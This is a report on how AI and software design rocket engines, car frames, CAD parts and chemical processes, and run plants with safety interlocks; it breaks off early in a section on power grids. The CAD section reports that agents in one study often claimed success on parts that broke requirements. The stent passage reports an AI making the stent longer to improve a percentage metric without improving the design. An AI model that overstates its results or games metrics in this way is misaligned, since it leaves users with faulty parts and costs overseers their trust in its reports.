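This approach can need thousands of simulations. A small wire antenna is quick to simulate, but the stent that GPT-6 Astra redesigned took about two hours per simulation, so running 10,000 simulations one after another would take more than two years.

*Topology optimisation* starts from a solid block and removes material. An engineer specifies where the block is held, which forces act on it and how much metal may remain. A finite element program then divides the block into small cells and calculates how each one deforms. The optimiser lowers the density of cells that carry little load, raises the density of those that carry more, and recalculates. A common rule sets the stiffness of a cell to x³ times that of solid metal, where x is its density between 0 and 1. A half-dense cell therefore uses half the metal but has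 only an eighth of the stiffness, so the optimiser tends to make cells either full or empty. The result suits only the forces the engineer entered. A bracket optimised for a downward pull may have no metal where a sideways knock would need it.

Engineers can also write their design rules as code. A simple rule for a cylindrical pressure chamber is that the wall thickness equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the allowed stress in the metal. At 5 megapascals (about 50 times atmospheric pressure), a 40-millimetre radius and an allowed stress of 100 megapascals, the wall must be 2 millimetres thick. Doubling the pressure doubles the thickness to 4 millimetres. But a thicker wall passes heat more slowly, so another rule has to recalculate the cooling. With enough linked rules, a program can design a whole engine from a few input numbers.

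### LEAP 71's engines

LEAP 71, a Dubai company founded by Josefine Lissner and Lin Kayser, has written such rules for rocket engines into a program called Noyron. TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* describes the first firing, in June 2024. The founders entered the propellants, thrust and combustion chamber pressure. Noyron generated the engine's geometry, including its cooling channels. It also predicted the engine's performance and wrote production instructions. It drew on Lissner's knowledge and information from 120 academic journals. Lissner can generate a model in about an hour on a fanless laptop. Two weeks before manufacture, the founders switched from alcohol and nitrous oxide to kerosene and liquid oxygen, which the test site could supply, and Noyron produced a new design.

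A company in Munich printed the engine in a copper alloy. The printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts the required areas with a laser and repeats the process. This method can make curved channels inside a wall, where no drill could reach. In this engine the channels narrowed to 0.8 millimetres, so leftover powder or metal shavings could block them.

By the morning of the test, nobody had scanned the channels for blockages. The engineers put the chamber in an ultrasonic bath, which turned murky and brought out specks of metal. The machinists had also run out of time to finish some of the inner bores. Before lighting the engine, the team blew nitrogen through it, aiming for 0.67 kilograms a second. The first run reached only 0.583, at a pressure of 24 bar, because the channels resisted the flow much more than Noyron had predicted. The second run reached 0.654 at 15 bar, probably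 because the first had cleared out debris. The engineers thought rough channel walls were the most likely cause of the extra resistance.

The engine then fired for 3.5 seconds and for 12 seconds, reached steady operation and was undamaged. Airborne Engineering, which runs the test site, also reports a long burn at 5 kilonewtons, enough to lift about 500 kilograms. After the test, LEAP 71 changed its rules for the cooling channels. The engine had stayed cooler than expected, at around 140°C, and TCT Magazine reports that the company updated Noyron's thermal models because of this.

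LEAP 71's next design was an aerospike, an engine whose exhaust flows along a central spike instead of through a bell. This type of engine works well over a wider range of altitudes, but the spike is difficult to cool. The research institute Fraunhofer ILT, which heat-treated the engine, confirms that a 5-kilonewton version fired successfully.

Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media in February 2026 that LEAP 71 had gone on to test a new engine every four weeks and that each one had worked. Outside partners confirm some of these firings, but the total and the absence of failures are the company's own claims. The company is more cautious about its methane engines. After firing two of them at about 20 kilonewtons, it told Davies of TCT Magazine that Noyron's kerosene engines were right the first time and that it was "close to achieving the same" for methane.

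The next engine is ten times larger, a 200-kilonewton LEAP 71 aerospike for a reusable spacecraft. In March 2026, Aspire Space (2026) announced that its supplier had finished printing the engine, and planned to fire it later in the year. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine*, it is a metre tall and was printed as a single piece of nickel alloy in 289 hours. The printer's maker says the build succeeded on the first attempt, but this is not evidence that the engine will work.

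### Whether this counts as AI

Kayser says Noyron consists of algorithms, physics and rules, and always gives the same output for the same input. That is not what most people now mean by AI, but in 2024 he described his aim to TCT Magazine as an "AI-built" rocket, and Fraunhofer ILT calls the aerospike "AI-authored". The label has some precedent, since programs that applied experts' rules were a major branch of AI in the 1980s.

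Kayser says engineers debug Noyron when a result is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with Fast Company Middle East's report that it "fine-tunes itself" after each test. People therefore do the learning, by working out why a prediction failed and rewriting the rule. Noyron proposes complete designs without help, but only for the kinds of engine its rules cover. Its engines are good evidence that software can automate much of the design of a familiar machine, but they provide little evidence of what a system that learns for itself could do.

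### Divergent's car frames

Carmakers usually build a car body from hundreds of sheet-metal parts. They stamp each part with its own steel dies, and robots weld the parts together while frames built for that model, called fixtures, hold them in place. A new model needs new dies and fixtures, and the carmaker recovers their cost only if it sells many cars.

Divergent Technologies, a Los Angeles company, redesigned the parts and the factory together. Engineers enter the requirements for a structure, and software optimises its weight, strength and cost, according to Digital Engineering 24/7. 3D printers then make the parts in metal, and robots join them. A spokesperson told Janes that the system can switch between products without new tooling or fixture changes.

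Wohlers Associates' *Additive Manufacturing and Artificial Intelligence Combine for an Automated Solution* describes how this worked for a small drone that Divergent built with the aircraft maker General Atomics. The redesign cut the structure from 180 parts to four. Divergent inspected every printed part and used the results to build a digital model of the drone. The assembly robots worked from that model, so they did not need a rigid frame to force each part into position. Each part took just under 13 hours to print, but assembly took less than 20 minutes.

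Neither change would have achieved much alone. Printing 180 conventional parts would have left all the joints in place, and a stamping plant could not easily have made the four complex ones. The factory also makes later changes cheaper. An engineer at Czinger, a sister company of Divergent that makes sports cars with printed structures, says in ASME's *3D Printing Meets High Performance in Czinger Hypercars* that his team can go back to an earlier version of a part and print it again.

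#### Cost and volume

Wohlers Associates reports that the drone cost half as much to develop, with estimated savings of 50 to 75% on each one built afterwards. Drones suit the method because the tooling for a conventional airframe would have to be paid for by a small order. Cars sell in much larger numbers, which spreads the cost of tooling further. In the table, which uses invented figures, a stamped frame needs $50 million of tooling and then costs $500, while a printed frame needs no tooling and costs $5,500.

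| Cars made | Stamped frame, each | Printed frame, each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,500 | $5,500 |
| 10,000 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| 300,000 | $667 | $5,500 |

Printing time is also a problem at high volumes. If a car frame took as long to print as the drone's four parts, about 52 hours, a plant making 300,000 cars a year would need about 1,800 printers running nonstop. Printers eight times as fast would cut that to about 220.

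Fortune (2017) reported that Divergent had raised $23 million for a platform meant to cut the cost of building cars, trucks and SUVs. Since then, its best-known car customers have been makers of expensive sports cars, including McLaren and Bugatti, and it has moved into defence, as one would expect from the cost comparison. In June 2026, Divergent (2026) announced a second factory and a 12-laser printer of its own design, and said the expansion would raise its annual output eightfold. The company needs faster printing to reach ordinary cars, but the extra capacity doesn't show that its cost per part is low enough.

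### Language models as mechanical engineers

LEAP 71 and Divergent rely on engineers who know what to ask for and can recognise a bad result. A language model could do more of this work if it could read a brief, build the part in computer-aided design (CAD) software and tell whether the part was right.

Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026), in *CADEngBench*, asked eight models from 2025 and 2026 to write programs that draw 300 mechanical parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but only 432 of those met all the stated requirements. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 30% of the parts. Models did much better at changing an existing part, with a best score of 72%. Some mistakes showed up only when the researchers changed a dimension. In one part, changing the flange radius also moved the bolt holes and resized a cone. At the smallest radius, the stress was three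 times that in the correct part.

In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 50 harder briefs drawn from patents, catalogues, engineering standards and student competitions. One asked for an off-road vehicle frame that could survive a rollover without buckling. None of 400 first attempts by agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met every requirement, and only one of another 400 did so after one round of feedback from a simulation. When GPT-5.5 could keep revising, it spent an average of 68 minutes per brief, fully solved 9 of the 50 and met 60.5% of the requirements on average.

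In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than all of these models, on cases from engineering practice.

| Task | Result | Longest run (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of part | 12 of 12 correct | 4 |
| Identify holes, slots and other machined features | 3 of 6 fully correct | 121 |
| Rebuild parts from engineering drawings | 6 of 8 cases had only valid solids | 68 |
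| Design parts from a written description | 12 of 12 met the listed requirements | 197 |
| Rebuild parts from pictures | 6 of 6 valid, with errors of detail | 221 |
| Turn a finished shape into an editable model | 4 of 11 survived all ten test changes | 112 |

The perfect score on written descriptions overstates the quality of the designs, some of which had gaps or missing mechanical connections that the requirements did not mention. Astra also had trouble making parts that fit together. Only one of three sets it rebuilt from drawings could be assembled properly.

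The most expensive errors are likely to be those that an agent reports as successes. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested four older models on 13 parts. When the models worked in a single attempt, they claimed to have finished 98% of the time, but in 14.1% of attempts the part looked sound and broke a requirement. The rate of these failures fell to 3.2% (5 of 156 attempts) when the test software made agents check measurements of the final part before claiming to be done. It was 9.0% (14 of 156) when agents received the same measurements but could skip the final check. Just over half of the improvement therefore came from enforcing the check, which a company could do today at little cost.

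### Choosing the loads

A simulation can only test a part against the loads that someone has entered. In *VFEAgent* (2026), a study of language models that set up such simulations, GPT-5 scored 0.81 out of 1 for specifying how a part is held but only 0.39 for the loads on it, and none of the other three models did better on loads. Many design agents avoid this problem by taking the loads as inputs. The one in *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), for example, is given the supports and forces, and tries to use as little material as possible while keeping the part two to five times stronger than it needs to be.

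*MechFoundry* (2026) describes an agent that chooses supports, loads and materials for itself. It worked on 50 everyday and engineering objects from brief descriptions alone. Other language models graded its choices, so the results are only a first indication of how well it chooses. Choosing loads is difficult because it requires predicting how people will use and misuse the part. A chair has to hold someone sitting on it, but also someone who tips it back on two legs or stands on it to change a light bulb.

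The requirements need similar care. While Starostina and colleagues were developing their stent experiment, the AI sometimes made the stent longer, which reduced its shortening as a percentage without improving the design. The researchers therefore set the limit in millimetres instead. They also optimised the stent for expansion alone, because a simulation that includes squeezing it onto the balloon and the resulting damage takes 17 to 39 hours.

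### Wear, test stands and certification

A part can break under a load well below its strength if the load repeats often enough, because small cracks grow a little each time, a process called fatigue. If a part's life falls with the fifth power of the stress, and the real stress is 15% higher than the simulated one, the part will last about half as long as predicted. Fatigue is especially hard to predict in printed metal because cracks can start at tiny pores and rough surfaces, and the inside of a curved channel 0.8 millimetres wide is hard to polish.

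Engineers can speed up some of these tests. A machine that shakes a bracket 50 times a second can load it ten million times in 56 hours. Corrosion and slow stretching at high temperature are harder to speed up, because extra heat may cause a different kind of damage. LEAP 71's first engine ran for a total of 15.5 seconds on its test day, which is little evidence of how a reusable engine would hold up when it has to burn for minutes on every flight.

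Physical tests also turn up faults that designers missed. In an MIT challenge, students used AI assistants to help build small jet engines. One team's test ended early when the rotor rubbed against its housing and seized, according to MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?*. The team had also lost weeks to late suppliers.

Faster design makes little difference if engines then wait much longer for a test. Engineers at LEAP 71's first firing told TCT Magazine of engines that took two months to develop and then waited up to 18 months for a test stand. With a wait that long, eliminating the development time would shorten the 20-month total by only 10%. Building more test stands, which is ordinary construction work, would help much more.

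Aircraft and spacecraft parts also need certification, meaning that an authority or customer accepts evidence that they are safe. Kayser argues that rules written as code make this easier, because every assumption is on record and anyone can rerun the program and get the same design. He has a point about the design, and a language model that gives a different answer each time would be harder to certify. But the same file can produce stronger or weaker metal depending on the printer, powder and heat treatment, so certifiers still need evidence about the part itself. The Exploration Company, a European space firm, signed a five-year licence for Noyron and still does its own verification and testing of every design, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*.

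## Chemical processes developed and run by AI

A new chemical process usually begins in a laboratory, where chemists look for a recipe that works on a few grams of material. Engineers then adapt it to equipment thousands of times larger, and operators run the finished plant for decades. AI systems now choose the experiments in some laboratories and set the valves in parts of a few plants. There is much less evidence of AI doing the engineering in between, which includes designing the plant.

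### Robot laboratories

A robot laboratory runs experiments in a closed loop. Software proposes a recipe, robots carry it out, an instrument measures the product, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next recipe. The loop works best when tests are quick and cheap and produce a number the software can use.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) describes how it works. Calculations first identify compounds that should be stable. A model trained on published recipes then proposes up to five sets of starting powders for each compound, by analogy with similar compounds, and a second model proposes a furnace temperature. Robot arms mix the powders, load them into one of four furnaces, grind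 the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer, which records the angles at which the powder scatters X-rays. These angles depend on the arrangement of the powder's atoms. Other models use the resulting pattern to identify the compounds present and estimate their amounts.

If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program plans a new attempt. It keeps a list of observed reactions between pairs of powders and avoids routes that stall before the target forms. In one case, the starting powders for a calcium iron phosphate first turned into two compounds that were almost as stable as the target, so little energy was left to drive the last step. The program found a route through a different intermediate that left nearly ten times as much energy for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

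The team originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The following year, Chemistry World reported on a critique that concluded the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One problem was that compounds with similar structures can scatter X-rays at nearly the same angles, which makes them hard to tell apart. Another was that the calculations give every atom a fixed place, while in many real compounds two metals share the same places at random. The A-Lab counted both the ordered and disordered versions as successes, so a "new" compound could be a disordered one that chemists already knew.

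The researchers rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, and independent reviewers checked the result. Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* removes one compound mistakenly included in the training data and calls four others inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes out of 57, or 63%. It also explains that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. This clarification matters more than the lower count, because making a known compound without help is useful but is not a discovery. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robot laboratories, concludes that the corrected record supports the claim that the A-Lab can run a series of syntheses automatically.

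The feedback loop also contributed less than the headline suggests. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and the program that learned from failures added six. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked, and many of the successful samples contained a lot of by-product. In 11 of the 17 clear failures, the reaction ran too slowly. The researchers obtained two more targets by grinding up some of these samples and heating them again at a higher temperature. Regrinding is a standard step in this kind of chemistry, but the A-Lab's software could not choose it.

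*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* also describes a newer laboratory, Rainbow, which made 3,648 batches of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light. It looked for recipes that gave bright, pure light at six target colours, then scaled up the synthesis 30-fold. Progress is slower for materials that need high temperatures or many steps, according to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026).

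### GPT-5 and cell-free proteins

The largest published experiment in which a language model ran a robot laboratory was on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins outside living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and mix the contents, called lysate, with sugars, salts, amino acids, an energy source and DNA that encodes the protein. About twenty ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to work out by reasoning alone.

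OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and gave it the goal of lowering the cost per gram of a test protein. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the method. GPT-5 filled in a form for each plastic plate of 384 tiny wells. Each plate held up to 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Conventional software rejected any plate that the robots could not make. The robots put 20 microlitres, less than a drop, in each well and usually kept the plate at 30°C for 20 hours. They then measured how brightly each well glowed, because the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

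| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from memory, and staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could measure them accurately |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the first results |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe, and staff improved the DNA and lysate |
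| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | much the same as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | staff selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

The rounds in the table add up to 480 plates and about 28,000 mixtures, although Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the more familiar figure of 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, which covers all the plates run in the six months.

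The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, about 40% less than the previous best of $698, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. By a rough calculation from the published costs, about $134 of the $276 saving came from producing 27% more protein per litre, which lowered the cost of lysate and DNA per gram. Another $108 came from using less lysate and DNA in each litre, and $34 came from cheaper chemicals.

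GPT-5 probably deserves little credit for that last part. The standard protocol put 25% lysate and a fixed amount of DNA into every well, whereas Olsen's recipe used 30% lysate and about 1.7 times as much DNA. With Olsen's quantities and the same yield, the cost would have been about $530 a gram, a fall of 24%.

The higher yield is also hard to credit to the model alone. Costs fell sharply in round 3, when GPT-5 was given its tools and Olsen's paper, and the staff improved the DNA and lysate. Smith and colleagues compared their yield with the yield Olsen's group had published, so differences between the two laboratories' lysates may account for some of the gap. GPT-5's requests for ingredients are better evidence of its chemical judgement. Before it had Olsen's paper, it requested ribose, potassium phosphate and cheaper forms of the building blocks of RNA, all of which were important to Olsen's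 savings.

People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought the supplies GPT-5 specified when they were available. The laboratory ran thousands of tests, and only two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, which cannot make protein. The checking software passed the plate because the robots could prepare it.

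OpenAI says nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 others, and only six were detectable in a standard laboratory test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. The cost of $422 per gram also applies to small tubes that people filled by hand, not to the plates that the robots used.

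### Why a process changes with size

In those tubes the cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre, compared with 0.66 in a 96-well plate and 0.29 in the 384-well plates, although each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres. The tubes had 5 square millimetres of surface for each cubic millimetre of liquid, the 96-well plates had 3 and the 384-well plates had 1. Smith and colleagues think oxygen is the likely reason, since it enters through the surface. Shaking may also have contributed, because the tubes were always shaken and most of the 384-well plates were not.

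A large tank has far less surface for its volume than the 384-well plates. A tank one metre deep and open only at the top has one square metre of surface per cubic metre of liquid, a thousandth as much as the plates. Producers compensate by blowing in air and stirring, which uses energy and can damage some proteins. Moving a process from the laboratory to a full-size plant, known as scale-up, therefore means finding out which conditions have changed and designing equipment to restore them.

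Heat is often the most dangerous of these changes. Suppose a reaction runs in cube-shaped tanks cooled on all six sides and gives off 20 kilowatts per cubic metre of liquid. The walls can remove 6 kilowatts per square metre when they are 20°C cooler than the liquid. These figures are invented, but the geometry applies to any tank.

| Length of each side | Volume (litres) | Wall area (m² per m³ of liquid) | Heat the walls can remove (kW per m³) |
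|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 | 60 | 360 |
| 1 m | 1,000 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 m | 27,000 | 2 | 12 |

The smallest tank can remove 18 times as much heat as the reaction produces, so a chemist might never notice that the reaction gives off heat. In the largest tank, the reaction produces 8 kilowatts per cubic metre more than the tank can remove, which warms a watery mixture by about 7°C in an hour. Many reactions roughly double in speed when the temperature rises by 10°C. After a rise of that size, the reaction would give off 40 kilowatts per cubic metre while the walls removed only 18, so the tank would keep getting hotter. Engineers can prevent this by putting cooling coils inside the tank, pumping the liquid through an outside cooler or adding one ingredient slowly, but each of these changes the process that the laboratory developed.

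Mixing also takes longer in larger vessels. A stirrer can blend a flask in about a second, but a large tank may take a minute or more. If an ingredient reacts faster than it spreads, the liquid near the inlet gets too much of it while the rest gets too little, and the excess can form by-products.

Other problems take a long time to appear. A laboratory usually starts each test with fresh, pure solvent, while a plant cleans and reuses its solvent. If the plant replaces 2% of the solvent on every pass and has no other way to remove an impurity, the impurity builds up to 50 times the amount that enters in one pass. Catalysts, the substances that speed up a reaction, also wear out. A catalyst that loses 0.1% of its remaining activity every hour has 99% left after a ten-hour test but 37% after 1,000 hours. A robot laboratory would probably miss the early loss, because measurements of the same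 mixture in Ginkgo's plates typically varied by about 17%.

AI can make scale-up cheaper by predicting some of these effects, but it cannot run many full-size tests. GPT-5 could learn from tens of thousands of results because each test used so little liquid. A pilot plant that completed one run a day would need almost a century to do 36,000. Rainbow's 30-fold increase is small compared with the 27,000-fold difference between the smallest and largest tanks in the table.

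### Two valves at Yokkaichi

AI has a longer record in running finished plants, though each system covers only part of a site. The best-documented case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points, and this column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam.

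Most plants control such things with PID controllers. Each compares a measurement with its target and moves a valve according to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Larger plants often add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the PID controllers' targets. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese company that supplies the Yokkaichi plant's control system, says PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and advanced process control works poorly when there is rapid evaporation or materials change. At Yokkaichi, rain or snow could suddenly cool the column, and neither method could keep it steady. Operators therefore set two valves by hand, day and night.

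Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a control rule from relatively few trials. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column from its design data and trained the controller there. The engineers then checked the controller's decisions, including its responses to problems, against past records. For a period after that, the software proposed valve settings from live data and operators entered them. The engineers let the software move the valves itself only after this stage.

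The controller ran the column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. The product met its standards, and operators mostly watched, though they could return to the normal control system at any time. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes a member of the plant's production team who received several calls from operators asking whether they should stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. He also said that the AI can operate both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do.

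ENEOS Materials made the controller permanent in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. The company has not published that steam's share of the column's total, but if it was a fifth, for example, the column's total steam use would have fallen by 8%.

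Yokogawa also reported that the same AI model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But the company later wrote that a new, more stable version took over in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the evidence that a learned controller keeps working after its plant changes is weaker than Yokogawa first suggested. The project had taken 18 months by the end of the 35-day trial. Most of the effort presumably went into the simulator and the checks, and much of that work would have to be repeated for a different process.

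### From one column to larger units

At an oil refinery in Kawasaki, ENEOS has gone further with the main distillation unit, which separates crude oil into products such as petrol and diesel. ENEOS (2024) says that an AI system it developed with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, has run the unit continuously since January 2024. The system follows 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that the unit has as many as 930 sensors and that the AI is more stable and efficient than manual operation. None of these accounts gives figures for the improvement.

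Aramco and Yokogawa have since put several learned controllers to work together at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers run the unit that removes acidic gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas by washing it with a liquid called amine. Steam then drives these gases out of the amine so that it can be reused. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that, in preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* says that a detailed evaluation is still under way. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a detailed simulator, so the method did rely on a model of the plant, although Engineer Live claims that it needs no predefined model.

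The most ambitious plan is at Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates, where the plastics maker Borouge wants to run full-scale operations from an AI-driven control room. In January 2026, Borouge and Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, completed a trial in a working plant. The results suggest the system could cut downtime by 20% and operating costs by up to 15%, according to WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026). These figures are estimates, not measured savings.

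Other companies use AI only to advise. Evonik, a German chemical company, trained models on more than a million process simulations to recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review the recommendations before changing anything. Daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced the system in late 2024, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. At a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, a Honeywell system that predicts alarms has forecast five events an average of 12 minutes ahead, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. That is enough time for an operator to act, but the article does not include the number of false warnings.

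The savings at these sites are not directly comparable, because Evonik's 6% is a share of all the steam used in one process, while Yokkaichi's 40% is a share of the steam used for one task. Evonik's result is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the plant could have contributed. It still suggests that a plant can get part of the benefit of AI without giving it control of the valves.

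These are all cases of substitution, since the columns, pipes and product stayed the same. People also set the goal. Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped develop FKDPP, told Yokogawa that designing the reward is the key to the method.

Steadier control could still lead to redesign. The Yokkaichi controller keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level, and the plant's staff want to reduce this to about 2%. If the level must never fall below 40% of the column's range, for example, a controller that may stray by 5 points needs a target of at least 45%, while one that may stray by 2 points can aim for 42%. Engineers could use the smaller margin to build smaller vessels or storage tanks in a new plant, but none of these companies has reported doing so.

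### Interlocks and safety standards

Plants that let AI move valves keep safety systems outside its control. An interlock prevents an action unless certain conditions hold, for example by blocking a pump from starting while its outlet valve is closed. An emergency shutdown system stops the process when a measurement passes a fixed limit. The companies at Yokkaichi and Fadhili connected the learned controllers to the existing control systems and left these safety systems in place.

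Engineers call this kind of protection functional safety, and its basic standard across industry is IEC 61508. Egawa and Mariani (2022) explain in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* that the standard covers "safety functions", each of which brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in a specific hazardous event. The standard also treats failures as probabilities, which shows why a fixed interlock is so valuable.

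Suppose a learned controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise dangerously once a year, and the interlock fails to respond one time in 1,000. An accident would then happen about once in 1,000 years. Without the interlock, an accident would happen about once in ten years even if the controller were ten times more reliable. The 1,000-year figure assumes that the controller and the interlock fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty pressure gauge, the interlock may not help, so engineers usually give it its own sensor.

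Operating experience cannot easily replace the interlock. To show with 95% confidence that a controller causes fewer than one such failure in 1,000 years, a company would need about 3,000 years of operation without one. Even if the Yokkaichi controller had run for four years without coming close to an accident, that record would rule out only rates above about three such failures every four years. Simulation can cover many more years, but only for the faults its makers included.

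Other methods of proof work less well on learned controllers than on ordinary software. ISO/IEC's draft report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) lists several reasons. Engineers often lack a complete specification of what the AI should do, tests can cover only some of the possible situations, and conditions may drift from those in the training data. An interlock that closes a valve at 10 bar is much easier to check, because an engineer can raise the pressure and see whether the valve closes.

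The report covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard equipment run by AI, and AI that helps to design safety functions. Egawa and Mariani set out three ways to make a system with a learned component safer:

- A simple conventional controller, or a shutdown, takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions.
- A supervisor lets the AI choose freely within limits that are known to be safe, and blocks everything else.
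- Several AI systems, preferably built by different teams with different data, vote on what to do.

They recommend voting when engineers have neither a safe fallback nor known limits. Chemical plants usually have both, because they ran before the AI arrived, so companies have little reason to rely on voting. Similar limits constrain the learned controllers that cool some data centres, which a later section describes. Ginkgo's laboratory also used a kind of supervisor, since GPT-5 could choose ingredients only within set volumes. The plate that held only sugar shows that such limits don't ensure sensible choices. A plant controller could likewise stay within every safety limit and still produce a tank of unsaleable butadiene.

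Formal requirements still lag behind the technology. The ISO/IEC report published in 2024 is guidance, so a plant cannot be certified against it. Its successor was still in draft this year, and comments on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives example applications, closed in April 2026. Until such documents are final, a company that wants AI to set its own safety limits would have to persuade regulators and insurers case by case. Keeping the existing interlocks is much cheaper and sacrifices little performance as long as the best operating point lies inside the limits. The loss would be greater in a plant designed from the start for steadier control, where the most profitable conditions might lie beyond limits that engineers chose with human operators in mind.

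## Planning and running the power grid

A power grid is the network of lines that carries electricity from power stations to homes, factories and other users. Operators in control rooms run it from minute to minute, while planners decide which lines, power stations and large users to add. AI has made more progress in planning than in control rooms. It has done little to shorten the long waits for new connections, because rules, permits and equipment cause as much of the delay as slow calculations do.

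### What a grid has to do every second

Grids store very little electricity, so generators have to produce what customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, they slow down, the frequency of the current falls, and equipment starts to disconnect itself to avoid damage. Operators also have to keep the power on each line below a limit, because an overloaded line heats up and sags. They must run the grid so that it keeps working if any one line, transformer or generator suddenly fails. Engineers call this the N−1 rule.

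Operators cannot choose power's route, because electricity spreads over all the paths open to it. In a hypothetical grid, lines of equal length connect three places, A, B and C. The line from A to C can carry 150 megawatts (MW) and the other two can carry 200 MW each. A town at C uses 300 MW. A power station at A charges $20 per megawatt-hour, one at B charges $50 and one in the town charges $100. The path from A to C through B is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries a third of A's power and the direct line carries two-thirds.

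| Plan | Output at A, B and C (MW) | Flow on line A–C (MW) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest supply | 300, 0, 0 | 200 (overloaded) | $6,000 |
| Every line within its limit | 150, 150, 0 | 150 | $10,500 |
| Also survives any one loss | 150, 0, 150 | 100 | $18,000 |

The line is overloaded by only 50 MW, but the operator has to move 150 MW of production from A to B to fix it, because a third of B's power also reaches the town through A. The second plan still breaks the N−1 rule, because if the line from B to C failed, the line from A to C would have to carry all 300 MW and would disconnect too. The third plan brings in no more than that line could carry alone, and keeps the power station at B on standby in case another station fails.

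Operators can sometimes avoid such costs by changing the network. Suppose the line from A to C could carry 300 MW, but the line from A to B could carry only 50 MW and the cheapest plan would put 100 MW on it. Moving 75 MW of production to B would remove the overload at a cost of $2,250 an hour. Switching off the line from A to B would remove it at no cost, although the operator would still have to check what would happen if the remaining line from A failed. Substations also have switches that split the lines meeting there into separate groups, so a large grid has far more possible arrangements than anyone could check by hand.

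### Agents that learn to run a network

RTE, the French grid operator, and its partners set up a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network" to test whether software could find good grid arrangements. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first, in which agents ran a simulated grid for several days in five-minute steps. The grid was tiny, with 20 lines and five generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

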